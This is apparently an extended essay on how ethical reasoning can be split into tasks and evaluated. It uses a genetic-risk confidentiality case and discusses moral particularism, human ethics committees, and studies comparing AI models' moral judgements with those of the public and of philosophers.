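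To follow through, the adviser posts a letter, makes an entry in the record and sets a date for checking whether Maria's doctor has replied. An administrator could verify all three. The records wouldn't show whether she would have persisted if Josef had complained to the hospital's director, but her colleagues would know more about that.

Hospitals often rely on people close to the work of ethics committees to judge it. *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees* reviewed 29 articles. In one study, researchers read the minutes of committee meetings, surveyed 21 current and former members and interviewed 14. Another study surveyed 45 people who had requested consultations. Committee members know the work, but they have an interest in a favorable evaluation. People who request consultations can say whether the advice was useful to them, but perhaps not whether it was right.

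### How well-meaning people fail

The philosopher Adam Morton argues in *Moral Incompetence* that people with good principles and intentions cause a lot of harm because they fail to think moral situations through. His examples correspond to different steps of the adviser's work.

One of them is Ruth, a professor who has just chaired a student's oral exam. The student, Sam, has passed, but the examiners agree that he isn't suited to research. Ruth tells him so in her office straight away. She tries to be kind, but she doesn't know that her kindness never comes across. Sam falls into a dangerous depression. Ruth had the facts and a defensible aim, but she went wrong in explaining. She could have spoken first to colleagues who knew Sam better, or begun with a long talk about his plans. None of the four lists has a separate entry for self-knowledge, which Ruth lacked. ASBH does include it, as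 the task of identifying one's own experiences, values and intuitions and how they might influence a consultation.

George promises Michael, a former lover, that he will recommend him as the best candidate for a job. He then makes the same promise on behalf of Wilma, whose work is excellent. Morton sees two separate failings: George didn't foresee that the promises would conflict, and people in his position often don't think of the better ways to resolve such a conflict. Morton would give the strongest recommendation to the better candidate and write to both of them to take back the promises. George would have to think of that option before he could evaluate it.

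Teresa withdraws from consideration for a promotion out of sympathy for a colleague who also wants it. Teresa may have children to support, and this may be her last chance. She has ignored her own interests or given them too little weight, which Morton thinks is a moral mistake even though it looks like generosity.

Morton also discusses two politicians, Woodrow Wilson and Cato the Younger. Wilson failed to get the United States into the League of Nations partly because he couldn't see that his opponents had principled objections, so he abused them when he should have tried to persuade them. Cato defended the Roman Republic by refusing to compromise with Pompey, Caesar or the wealthy middle class, and they united against the Senate. An examiner who marked each of Cato's refusals separately might have passed them all and missed that their combined effect was disastrous.

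Morton compares moral competence to riding a unicycle. People with good balance and good coordination sometimes can't ride one, because it takes a particular combination of abilities working together. He thinks a person can similarly be good at thoughtful tasks in general but persistently bungle moral problems, even though there is no special moral faculty.

This is plausible, and most people have probably met someone like Ruth. But Morton made up Ruth, George and Teresa, and he admits he may be wrong about Cato and Wilson. His examples show how intelligent people could fail at particular steps, but not how often this happens or whether more intelligent people fail less often.

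### The tasks of moral theory

An adviser can also work on a general principle instead of a single case. Morton describes a "Kantian way" of doing this, in which a person labels the situation by its morally relevant features, states a principle for situations of that kind, and tests the principle. The adviser might label Maria's case "a patient refuses to warn a relative about a preventable disease" and state the principle that a doctor may override a patient's wishes and warn a relative if the warning could prevent serious harm to that relative.

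The next task is to look for a counterexample, a case where the principle gives the wrong answer. For example, Maria might once have told her own doctor that she never wants to hear about her genetic risks. The principle would still permit Josef's doctors to warn her, which many people would object to. The adviser could add "unless the relative has asked not to know" to her principle. But a relative might have made that request at eighteen and now have three children, so the adviser would have to reconsider the exception.

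She can also test whether her verdicts on different cases are consistent. If she would warn a sister but not a brother, she needs to find a difference between them that matters, or change one of the verdicts. One possible difference is that a brother has no risk of womb cancer. But he does have the higher risk of bowel cancer, so she would need to explain why that isn't enough reason to warn him.

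The products of these tasks are short, often just a sentence or an imagined case, and other philosophers usually judge them. Those philosophers can check quite strictly whether a principle has the consequence the critic claims, but they often disagree about whether that consequence is wrong. For example, someone who thinks that Maria ought to know whatever she once said will see no counterexample.

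Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define two tasks for AI models that help to separate these questions. In the first, the model gets a moral question q and predicts the distribution

P(j | q, π)

which is how likely people in a population π are to give each possible judgement j. In the second, the model gets the question and a moral theory T. It has to produce a judgement together with a justification that validly derives the judgement from the theory's principles and the morally relevant features of the case. A model could predict exactly what share of British adults would tell Maria, and still be unable to construct a utilitarian argument for telling her. It could also construct a flawless argument for a conclusion that most people reject.

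Researchers can check a prediction with a survey. Derivations are harder to grade, and Kierans and colleagues complain that researchers have no shared record of what each theory requires and what counts as applying it correctly. They want experts in several ethical traditions to help build one. That seems worth doing, but it would only provide a standard for questions such as what a Kantian should conclude about Maria, and the adviser would still have to decide how much weight to give Kant.

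### Which tasks have agreed standards?

People agree most about the beginning and end of the adviser's work. There are established ways to check a diagnosis, a statute or whether somebody posted a letter. Logic provides a standard for whether a recommendation follows from the reasons for it, or whether two verdicts contradict each other. There is no comparable standard for how much Maria's health should count against Josef's confidentiality, or for which of two principles is better when each has an awkward consequence. Listing the relevant reasons falls in between, since almost everyone would include a preventable cancer but people could disagree about including the estrangement.

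An experiment by Kilov and colleagues suggests that ordinary people have some shared standard for judging moral reasoning, but a fairly weak one. They asked 586 people to compare pairs of answers to 12 new moral cases. The answers came from six AI models, members of the public and professional philosophers. For each pair, the raters said which answer was better at identifying what mattered, weighing it, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and spotting missing information. On average, 73% of raters agreed on the better answer. With about eight raters per comparison, choosing at random would produce an average majority of about 64%.

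The raters did not prefer the philosophers' answers to the public's on any of the five tasks. Philosophers may have no special skill at such cases, or they may have skill that the raters, who were also members of the public, did not recognise. The researchers also chose the best of several answers from each group for each case, which probably made the public look better than a typical person would. The result makes it harder to treat philosophers' answers as the standard for everyone else's, but it isn't good evidence that an ethics adviser's training is useless.

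ASBH's exam has 100 scored multiple-choice questions. To set the pass mark, a group of experts estimates the probability that a minimally competent candidate would answer each question correctly. If the estimates average 0.7, the pass mark is 70, before an adjustment for measurement error. This method works for questions whose answers experts accept, such as what a professional code requires. But Ruth might correctly choose the best way to break bad news in a multiple-choice question and still break it badly. ASBH also requires at least 400 hours of consultation experience in the previous four years.

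Consistency is an attractive standard because it doesn't require an answer key. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 1,000 moral cases, first plain and then with irrelevant material added, such as extra details or an unrelated chat. A model that can pick out what matters should list the same features both times. The number of features often changed, but their overall meaning stayed similar. A model that misses the same thing every time would also pass this test, so the researchers rely on earlier evidence that models do well on plain cases. Similarity could also hide a serious omission. If a model listed ten features of Maria's case the first time and left out only her risk of womb cancer the second time, the two lists would still be very similar.

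## Is anything lost when ethical judgement is split into parts?

An adviser's tasks look separable on paper, but several philosophers have given reasons to think that dividing up moral judgement destroys what is good about it. Put together, their views make an argument:

1. Splitting moral judgement into parts requires rules for doing each part well and for combining the results.
2. A fact can count one way in one case and another way in the next, so the rules would have to cover every combination of facts.
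3. Nobody could write down a set of rules that does this.
4. People who judge well manage without such rules.
5. So splitting moral judgement into parts loses something that good judges have.

The argument draws on Aristotle, who used the term practical wisdom for the ability to see and choose well in particular situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he thought that moral generalisations are true only in most cases, that no theory can fully cover every case, and that judgement depends on perception. The ethics adviser in Josef's case knows the rule that doctors keep secrets, but she needs practical wisdom to see whether Maria's case is an exception.

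### What a kind person sees

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) develops Aristotle's view with the example of kindness. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and acts for that reason. But sparing someone's feelings is sometimes wrong, for instance when another person has a right to something. Someone who couldn't recognise such cases would do wrong out of gentleness, and McDowell doesn't count that kind of gentleness as a virtue. So kindness requires a sense of fairness and, by the same reasoning, every other virtue. He concludes that virtue is a single sensitivity to what situations require, and that words such as "kindness" only mark similarities among the acts this sensitivity leads to.

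On this view, an examiner couldn't mark the adviser's kindness to Josef without also considering what was fair to Maria. But McDowell's standard for kindness is higher than the ordinary one. Most people know somebody who is kind but not very fair, and would find separate marks for the two informative.

McDowell also argues that a moral outlook is uncodifiable, meaning that no set of rules can capture it. However carefully someone wrote down their outlook as rules, a case would eventually come up where following the rules mechanically seemed wrong to them, even though they hadn't changed their mind. The adviser had this trouble with her exception for relatives who have asked not to know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* compares the search for moral principles to the search for a definition of knowledge, on which philosophers have spent whole careers without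 reaching agreement. One explanation is that none exists. The lack of agreement is fairly weak evidence for that, though, because a correct but extremely long rule would be just as hard to find.

McDowell argues that a good judge's ethical judgements needn't be arbitrary even if she isn't following a rule, stated or unstated. He uses an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and thinks he is still doing the same thing. Nothing he wrote earlier ruled this out. McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that pupils will go on normally, but that our confidence rests on a shared human sense of what is similar to what, not on a rule operating mechanically inside the pupil. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, ethical judgement can depend on it too without being arbitrary.

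A thousand good answers from a human adviser are strong evidence that her next answer will be good, because she shares so much with the people judging her. The same record from an AI system is probably weaker evidence, because its background is very different from theirs.

McDowell also objects to describing good judgement as weighing. When a situation calls for courage, he says, the danger is "silenced" for a courageous person, meaning that it is no reason at all to run away, rather than a reason that others outweigh. An adviser asked for weights that add up to 100 could still allow for this by giving silenced facts a weight of zero. Silencing also seems a poor description of Maria's case. Josef's wish for secrecy still matters after the adviser decides to write to Maria's doctor, which is why she leaves his name out of the letter.

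### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of holism about reasons, the claim that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case, a reason against it in another, and irrelevant in a third. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that the illegality of an act is usually a reason not to do it, but may be a reason to do it as a protest if the law interferes in private life. Similarly, Josef's request for secrecy normally counts in favour of silence, but if he had made it because he wanted Maria to get cancer, it would give the doctors no reason to keep quiet, and perhaps a reason to tell her sooner.

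Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, discusses two of Dancy's examples. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if you learn that it is stolen. Dancy also thinks that if the only way to get a pin out of a child's heel is painful, the pain doesn't count against doing it.

The example of the pin is unconvincing. Dancy agrees that a painless method would have been better, and the simplest explanation is that the pain counts against pulling out the pin but is outweighed. The stolen book is a better example, though one could reply that the full reason for returning a book is that you borrowed it from someone with a right to have it back, and this may always count in favour of returning it.

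Dancy's holism, the claim that a consideration can be a reason in one case and not in another, doesn't by itself rule out rules. "Return what you borrow, unless it was stolen" is a rule, yet it makes having borrowed something a reason to return it in some cases and not in others. McDowell's claim that ethical judgement can't be captured in rules follows only if the list of exceptions never ends.

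Holism shows that a fixed scale of points is a bad way to mark ethics. An examiner who always gave confidentiality 30 points out of 100 would badly misjudge the case if Josef wanted his sister to die. But a rubric for a single case only has to state what the facts count for in that case. The drawback is that somebody with good judgement has to write a new rubric for every case.

### Expertise without rules

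The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought that experts stop relying on rules. *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1991) describes five stages of learning a skill such as driving. A novice changes gear at a set speed. An advanced beginner has learned from experience to change gear when the engine sounds strained. A competent driver chooses a plan, such as slowing down for a bend, and attends to what matters for that plan. A proficient driver senses straight away that she is going too fast, but still has to decide what to do. An expert takes her foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

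In a test of this idea, Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, added up numbers he heard as beeps at about one per second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own. This suggests that a strong player can find good moves with very little conscious calculation. But the experiment involved only one player, and it doesn't rule out that he would have played better with time to think.

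If ethics is a skill like these, moral learning should follow a similar path. Dreyfus and Dreyfus imagine a child who has learned never to lie and so tells a killer where a friend is hiding. The friend dies, and the child regrets telling the truth and adopts a looser maxim that permits lying when the truth might seriously hurt someone. That maxim fails in some cases too. With enough experience, the child grows into an adult who lies or tells the truth as the situation demands, without consulting any maxim.

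In a reply to critics, Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) quote the charge that this theory of pure intuition is inconsistent with data on experts. The 1991 paper is more moderate than the charge suggests, because it says that wise experts also question their intuitions. They review how they came to see the situation as they do, focus on things they had dismissed, and talk to people who disagree. An ethics committee at its best does much the same, so the theory leaves more room for deliberation than it first appears to.

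Dreyfus and Dreyfus give reasons a smaller role than McDowell does. They are troubled by Aristotle's requirement that a virtuous person choose an act for its own sake, and think we can tell whether someone is courageous only by watching their spontaneous responses in many situations. McDowell keeps the requirement, since the kind person he describes acts because the situation calls for it, even if they couldn't explain this very well. According to van Grunsven, Hubert Dreyfus saw himself as opposing McDowell on whether anyone can put ethical expertise into concepts at all. If Dreyfus is right, marking the adviser on her explanations would be a mistake, because they might have little to do with how she reached her advice.

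The philosopher Julia Annas takes a middle position. She also regards virtue as a skill learned through practice, but she expects a skilled person to understand what they are doing and be able to explain it. On this view, the adviser can leave Josef's name out of the letter without looking up a rule, but she should be able to explain why to a trainee in a way that helps the trainee with the next patient. This is the most plausible of these views for ethics advisers, whose job includes giving reasons to people like Josef. It is less clearly true of kindness in general, since many kind people are bad at explaining themselves.

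### Patterns that nobody can write down

Children learn what "wrong" means from a limited number of examples, and then apply the word to cases they have never seen. The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) see this as a problem for anyone who thinks that wrong acts have nothing in common that we could describe without using moral words. If a concept followed no pattern, people could not learn it from examples. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* describes someone who hears about a broken promise and thinks breaking it was wrong, then decides it was right after learning that it saved a life, then goes back to thinking it was wrong after learning that many more people died as a result. Each change follows a new fact, and most people would probably change their minds in the same direction.

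*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) offers a limited defence of the view they attack. McDowell had already discussed how people learn from so few examples, which he thought would be even harder to explain if learning meant extracting a universal formula, since the pupil would have to guess it. It is simpler to suppose that, because people are alike in many ways, a few examples are enough to extend a pupil's sense of which situations are similar.

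A trained neural network shows how both sides could be partly right. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, explain that nobody gives such a network rules for its subject. A learning procedure adjusts the strengths of its connections until the network produces the desired output for each training example. The network can then respond to new examples, though its designers may be unable to say what pattern it has learned. So wrong acts could follow a pattern, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue, even if nobody could write or use a list of principles that captured it. If a network's verdicts matched a wise person's in every possible case, its connection strengths would be a kind of code for her moral outlook. McDowell would presumably doubt that any network could match her in every case.

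A network may also learn the wrong pattern. Dreyfus and Dreyfus retell a legend about an army that trained a network to spot tanks hidden in a wood. It did well, even on pictures it hadn't seen in training, but failed on a new set. The pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. They concluded that a network would need to share the brain's architecture and a human upbringing to generalise as people do. That now looks too pessimistic, because language models share little of either and often give sensible answers to new moral cases. But a model could still learn the wrong pattern, such as recommending a letter whenever a file mentions a sister with a genetic risk, and an examiner would find out only by including a case with a sister whom no letter could help.

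### Marking a skill without rules

A skill can be measured even if it can't be reduced to rules. Nobody can write down rules for playing chess like Kaplan, but chess federations rate players quite precisely from their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the word "and", which is used differently in "two and two make four" and "And what do you think you are doing?" Speakers use the word correctly without a single rule that covers all its uses, and a language teacher can easily tell who has mastered it.

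The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes principles that explain what makes an act right from principles that guide people when they act. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is but is useless as advice. An investor's clients can still measure her returns. Similarly, an ethics examiner needs to tell good answers from bad ones but doesn't need instructions for producing good ones.

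The argument against splitting moral judgement is weakest when applied to marking. Marking the parts of a judgement requires people who can recognise good work, not rules for each part, and those people can see the whole case while they mark one part of it. The argument is stronger against dividing the work itself between people. If one adviser lists the facts and another sees only "patient asks for secrecy", the second adviser can't tell whether the request is a reason for silence or a sign of malice.

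Ethics has no clear test of success like checkmate in chess, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus acknowledge. They define expert performance in ethics as whatever recognised ethical experts do and approve of, which they admit is circular, though not viciously so. In practice, this means people have to score ethical performance, and the scores can't be much better than those people's judgement.

### The experiments of Kilov and colleagues

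Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments, the second of which compared models, philosophers and the public on new cases. In both, human raters judged answers to 12 cases on the same five tasks, from identifying what mattered to spotting missing information. The six models, all now old, were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. In each experiment, 22 members of the public answered three cases each.

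The first experiment used cases from published research and 590 raters. No philosophers took part. In one case, Emma, a technology reviewer, finds that a product is poor and possibly harmful. The text asks whether she should criticise it publicly and risk her relationship with the company, or keep quiet, so whoever wrote it has already picked out everything that matters to her decision.

For the second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished cases, removed morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. In one case, Ethan visits a family who want to adopt a cat. The description includes the warm day, the sound of a train, and three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him. He reports that the home isn't suitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The case ends with the question of what else he should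 do, if anything, with no mention of neglect.

The researchers gave each model a score, β, for each task, with the public's score fixed at zero. The chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to the public's is then

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features in the published cases, which gives it a 58% chance. The table shows this chance for every model that differed significantly from the public.

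| Task | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | GPT-4o 58%, o1 56%, DeepSeek 54%, Claude 53% | DeepSeek 47%, Gemini 45%, Claude 41% |
| Weighting them | GPT-4o 57%, o1 56%, Claude 54% | Gemini 46%, Claude 42% |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o 54% | None |
| Reaching a conclusion | Llama 55% | None |
| Spotting missing information | DeepSeek 55%, Llama 55%, GPT-4o 54%, Gemini 54% | Gemini, above 50% |

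In the published cases, no model was significantly worse than the public at anything. In the new cases, three models were worse at identifying what mattered and none was better. The effects are modest, since even Claude's answers, which did worst, would win about two in five comparisons.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that existing tests probably overestimate models' ethical competence, because the people who write the cases have already picked out the relevant details. If so, the problem is widespread. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found only one that gave models raw information to sort through, and only three that tested whether models could tell when they needed to know more.

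But the experiments don't show that irrelevant detail caused the reversal. Instead of adding detail to the first experiment's cases, the second used different cases, different respondents, and mostly British rather than mostly North American raters. Since β compares each model with the public, a better set of public answers would have lowered every model's score. The models' training data probably also included some of the published cases, such as the famous one about Heinz, who can't afford a drug for his dying wife. And in some of the new cases, the ethical issue isn't very well hidden. One states outright that governments could use a company's software to track dissidents.

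### A further task, or more than the parts?

If the irrelevant detail did cause the reversal, that would show that earlier tests had left out a task, not that moral judgement is more than its tasks. Raters were able to mark how well each answer identified what mattered. On the new cases, Gemini's marks were lower than the public's for identifying and weighting features but higher for spotting missing information, as one might expect if these are partly separate skills.

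If ethical judgement is more than the tasks it is split into, some answers would have to be good on every task and still poor overall. Kilov and colleagues couldn't have found any such answers, because they didn't ask raters which answer was better overall. They also didn't test whether scores on the five tasks correlate. The tasks weren't independent in any case, since a model that fails to list a feature can't give it a weight.

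McDowell could accept that noticing what matters is a task and still think that this task contains most of ethics. He describes someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Several facts about the evening could have moved them to do different things, and they had no ranking fixed in advance to help them choose. They used their whole understanding of how to live to see that the friend's trouble was what mattered, and after that they had little left to work out. This seems right about Ethan, who obviously ought to tell somebody about the children once he realises that they may be neglected. It is less convincing in Maria's case, where everyone can see both the cancer risk and the secret, and the hard part is deciding between them.

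A better experiment would split the work itself. One person would read a case and list the relevant features, a second would see only the list and weight the features, and a third would write the advice from the weighted list alone. Each of the three would also answer other cases alone. If their advice was clearly worse as a team than alone, even though raters thought each step was good, this would be evidence that splitting moral judgement loses something.

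## What could count as success at ethical reasoning?

Testing whether a team gives worse ethical advice than one person, or a machine worse advice than a human, requires a way to tell good advice from bad. The possible measures are agreement with most people, agreement with experts, consistency across similar cases, stability when someone rewords the question, coverage of the relevant reasons, how expert the advice seems to its readers, and endorsement by later generations. An adviser's conduct is another, though it measures more than reasoning.

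These measures can rank the same advisers differently. Suppose three people answer the doctors' question about Maria. Ana writes a warm, confident page saying the doctors should phone Maria today. Ben recommends the letter that doesn't name its source, gives the reasons on each side and says what he doesn't know. Carla writes two sentences saying doctors must never break a confidence. The scores below, out of 100, are invented.

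| Measure | Ana: phone Maria | Ben: send the letter | Carla: keep the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the public | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| Agreement with ethics advisers | 15 | 60 | 25 |
| Consistency across like cases | 60 | 75 | 95 |
| Same verdict after rewording | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Coverage of relevant reasons | 40 | 90 | 20 |
| Perceived expertise | 85 | 65 | 35 |

Each adviser comes first on two measures. Ben has the highest average across all six, with 67, ahead of Ana with 54 and Carla with 48. But an examiner without experts or a list of relevant reasons would have to drop the two rows that depend on them, and then Ana would come first with 68, ahead of Ben with 63 and Carla with 61. Nobody can fill in a row for later generations yet.

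### Agreement with most people, now or later

Agreement with most people is easy to measure with a survey, and it is a reasonable way to catch advice that nearly everyone would find shocking. But a model's moral ratings can follow the same pattern as people's and still differ from them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) compares two older ChatGPT models with 940 people who rated 60 good, bad and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's average ratings, yet differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. Correlation only shows that ratings rise and fall together. If people rate three acts 3, 5 and 7 out of 10 and a model rates them 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is perfect, although the model is harsher about the first act and kinder about the third.

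A model can also match the majority while misjudging how divided people are. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas. The models agreed with people when most people agreed, but they missed the range of opinion when people were split, and they drew on fewer values than people did. In the invented figures above, someone who thought everybody would phone Maria would have picked the most popular answer but been wrong about 45% of the public.

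A more serious problem is that the majority can be wrong. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in Pennsylvania, campaigned against slavery in the 1730s, when many respectable Quakers owned slaves. The Quakers disowned him in 1738, but in 1776 the Philadelphia Quakers forbade their members to own slaves. Suppose that in 1738 an examiner had given Lay and a conventional neighbour a hundred moral questions and marked them by majority opinion, and that the two men disagreed only on ten questions about slavery. The neighbour would have scored 100 and Lay 90, because Lay would have lost marks on the ten questions where he was the better judge.

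The result also depends on whose opinions the examiner collects. Most people in South Carolina in 1740 were enslaved, so a survey of everyone there might well have found a majority against slavery. Lay offended respectable people, and theirs were the only opinions anybody would have thought to collect.

Marking answers by the views of later generations would correct Lay's score, but the results would arrive too late for anyone who needs an adviser now. Later opinion also isn't always better, as when Black Americans' right to vote became much less secure between 1870 and 1900. And an adviser with enough influence could lead later generations to agree with it. According to *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, a chatbot's advice already shifts people's moral judgements, so future agreement with today's chatbots might partly measure how many people used them.

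An examiner could use the past instead, for example by training a model only on texts written before 1700 and asking it about slavery. A model that condemned slavery would have shown that it can reason beyond the opinions it learned from. This seems a better test than waiting, though it works only for questions that people today are confident they have answered correctly.

### Agreement with experts

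Ethics advisers know more than the public about cases like Maria's, but making agreement with them the goal also has difficulties. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, illustrates one. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that a medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly it engaged four duties, including justice and respect for autonomy, and then said which response was right. The program worked out a rule that fitted all her verdicts and used it to predict her verdicts on new cases. It needed one definite answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and theories. A high score would show that MedEthEx agreed with its trainer.

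Somebody would also have to know that the trainer was good at ethics. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, whose papers on the subject include *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), points out that people have no independent way of checking this. Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can check a weather forecaster by comparing her forecasts with the weather. If it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, she is well calibrated. An ethics adviser might be 70% confident that the doctors ought to write to Maria's doctor, but nobody can observe whether the doctors ought to. People can only compare her verdicts with their own, so they will give the best marks to advisers who already agree with them. When an adviser disagrees, they can't tell which of them is mistaken.

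In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath observes that it seems odd to believe an act is wrong purely because an expert says so, but normal to believe a forecaster about rain. She thinks moral realists in particular need to explain this difference, because they hold that there are moral facts just as there are facts about the weather. *Limitations of Computational Morality* makes the related point that plans for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible.

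The problem looks less severe if examiners start with cases that hardly anyone disputes. An adviser who approved of selling patients' secrets to newspapers would fail, and examiners would need no theory of ethics to see why. People already trust forecasters about hurricanes on the strength of records built mostly on ordinary days, but anyone can check both kinds of forecast against the weather. In ethics, people would have to assume that someone who is right about the easy cases will be right about the hard ones. That assumption would have failed for many of Lay's neighbours, who were presumably right about theft and perjury.

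Examiners can also check the parts of an adviser's work that leave a record, such as predictions. Ben may predict that Josef will be angry about the letter but keep coming to the clinic. If Ben's predictions about patients are usually wrong, his advice is probably worse as a result. This check is useful but incomplete, because an adviser could predict everybody's reactions perfectly and still care about the wrong ones.

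Another possible record is what people think of the advice after living with it. Josef might say in five years that he is glad the doctors wrote. By then he would know things that nobody knew when they sent the letter, such as how it feels to have Maria back in his life. But people also tend to come to accept whatever happened, and if Maria had died of womb cancer, she couldn't give her opinion.

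Finally, some philosophers reply that ethics is not unusual in lacking an independent check. People can check a memory only against other memories and evidence they remember collecting, yet nobody concludes that all memories are equally reliable. Likewise, the lack of an independent check in ethics does not show that there are no moral experts. That seems correct, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between Ana and Ben. Having an AI model do the marking wouldn't help either, because the hospital would first have to know that the model was a competent judge. Kilov and colleagues call this an "acute bootstrapping problem".

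### Like cases and reworded questions

Examiners can measure consistency without deciding who is right. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar distinguishes three requirements that people often confuse. A consistent adviser gives the same answer to the same question, and a robust one still gives it when something morally irrelevant changes. A coherent adviser's answers to different cases make sense together.

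Lazar and his collaborators tested coherence with "ladders" of seven statements, each better than the one before. A ladder might start with saving ten lives and end with saving many thousands. Each model compared every rung of 100 ladders with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should prefer saving a thousand lives to restoring a museum at least as often as it prefers saving ten lives to restoring the museum. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, scored 10%.

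Someone's verdicts on cases may also not match their general values. MINT Lab describes a 2024 study that gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete situations. The models' abstract answers accounted for between 1% and 10% of the variation in their concrete ones, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Both models are now old, and the human figures are also low.

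It is easy to score well on consistency for bad reasons. Carla scores 95 because she gives every patient the same answer. Examiners also have to decide which cases are alike, and people can disagree about that. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) gave people and two GPT-3.5 models a set of dilemmas that included two about a runaway trolley. In one, you can save five people by diverting the trolley so that it kills one. In the other, you have to push someone off a bridge to stop it. Both the people and the models approved of sacrificing one person more often in impersonal dilemmas, like the first, than in personal ones, like the second. A strict utilitarian, who counts only the lives, would call this inconsistent, but someone who thinks it matters whether you use a person's body to stop the trolley would see it as a sign of good judgement.

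Changes of wording look like a safer test, since no moral theory makes the right answer depend on labels. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier study in which models chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the models often reversed their preferences. Swapping the two labels also affected the choices. The earlier study had distributed features such as age unevenly between the labels, so a model that favoured one label would have seemed to favour the old or the young. With a balanced set of cases, some of these apparent preferences disappeared, and the models chose more or less at random. When the cases involved no dilemma, the same models did well however the question was worded.

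These were early models and the self-driving cases are artificial, but other tests have produced similar results. MINT Lab reports that leading models in 2024 gave consistent answers only 60% to 80% of the time when researchers presented the same dilemma in different ways. Irrelevant differences in a description can lead people to contradict themselves too, but Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that such biases can be stronger in models than in people.

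Instability counts heavily against an adviser. If numbering the options differently would have reversed the advice about Maria, the doctors have learned nothing from that advice. Giving consistent answers counts much less in an adviser's favor, because both Carla and a recorded message would give the same answer to any wording.

### Coverage of relevant reasons

An examiner can instead list the considerations a good answer should mention and count how many appear. The rubrics in *MoReBench* are a more elaborate version of this. This method can distinguish between answers that reach the same verdict. For example, Ben and another adviser might both recommend the letter, but only Ben may have noticed that Maria could guess where the information came from.

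The obvious way to cheat on a checklist is to mention everything. If one of ten points is for a sensible recommendation, an answer that names every consideration and then advises the doctors to publish Josef's file would get 90%. It would also be a mistake to penalise an answer for being short. When Ethan sees hungry children while checking a home for a cat, "call child protection tonight" may be all he needs to hear, even though it covers very few considerations.

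Coverage also depends on who wrote the list. Human raters without the list could credit points that its author missed, but according to Lazar, an answer's length and style often sway such raters.

### Seeming like an expert

In Alan Turing's test, a computer passes if human judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. The philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version, in which the questions are about right and wrong. Because a machine might fail this test by giving noticeably better answers than people do, they also proposed a comparative version in which the judges say whose answers are more moral.

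Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both. They asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, they paired the best student answer with GPT-4's first reply. A sample of 286 American adults then compared the pairs, without knowing that a computer had written any of the answers.

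For each quality, such as intelligence, participants' scores ranged from −10 (GPT-4 chosen in all ten pairs) to +10 (the student chosen in all ten). The average was about −3.0 for intelligence, −2.1 for agreement and −1.2 for virtue, so participants chose GPT-4 about three more times than the students on intelligence and one more time on virtue. There was no difference on compassion. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. The typical participant got seven out of ten right. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers were better. Participants also said they had relied on word choice and length.

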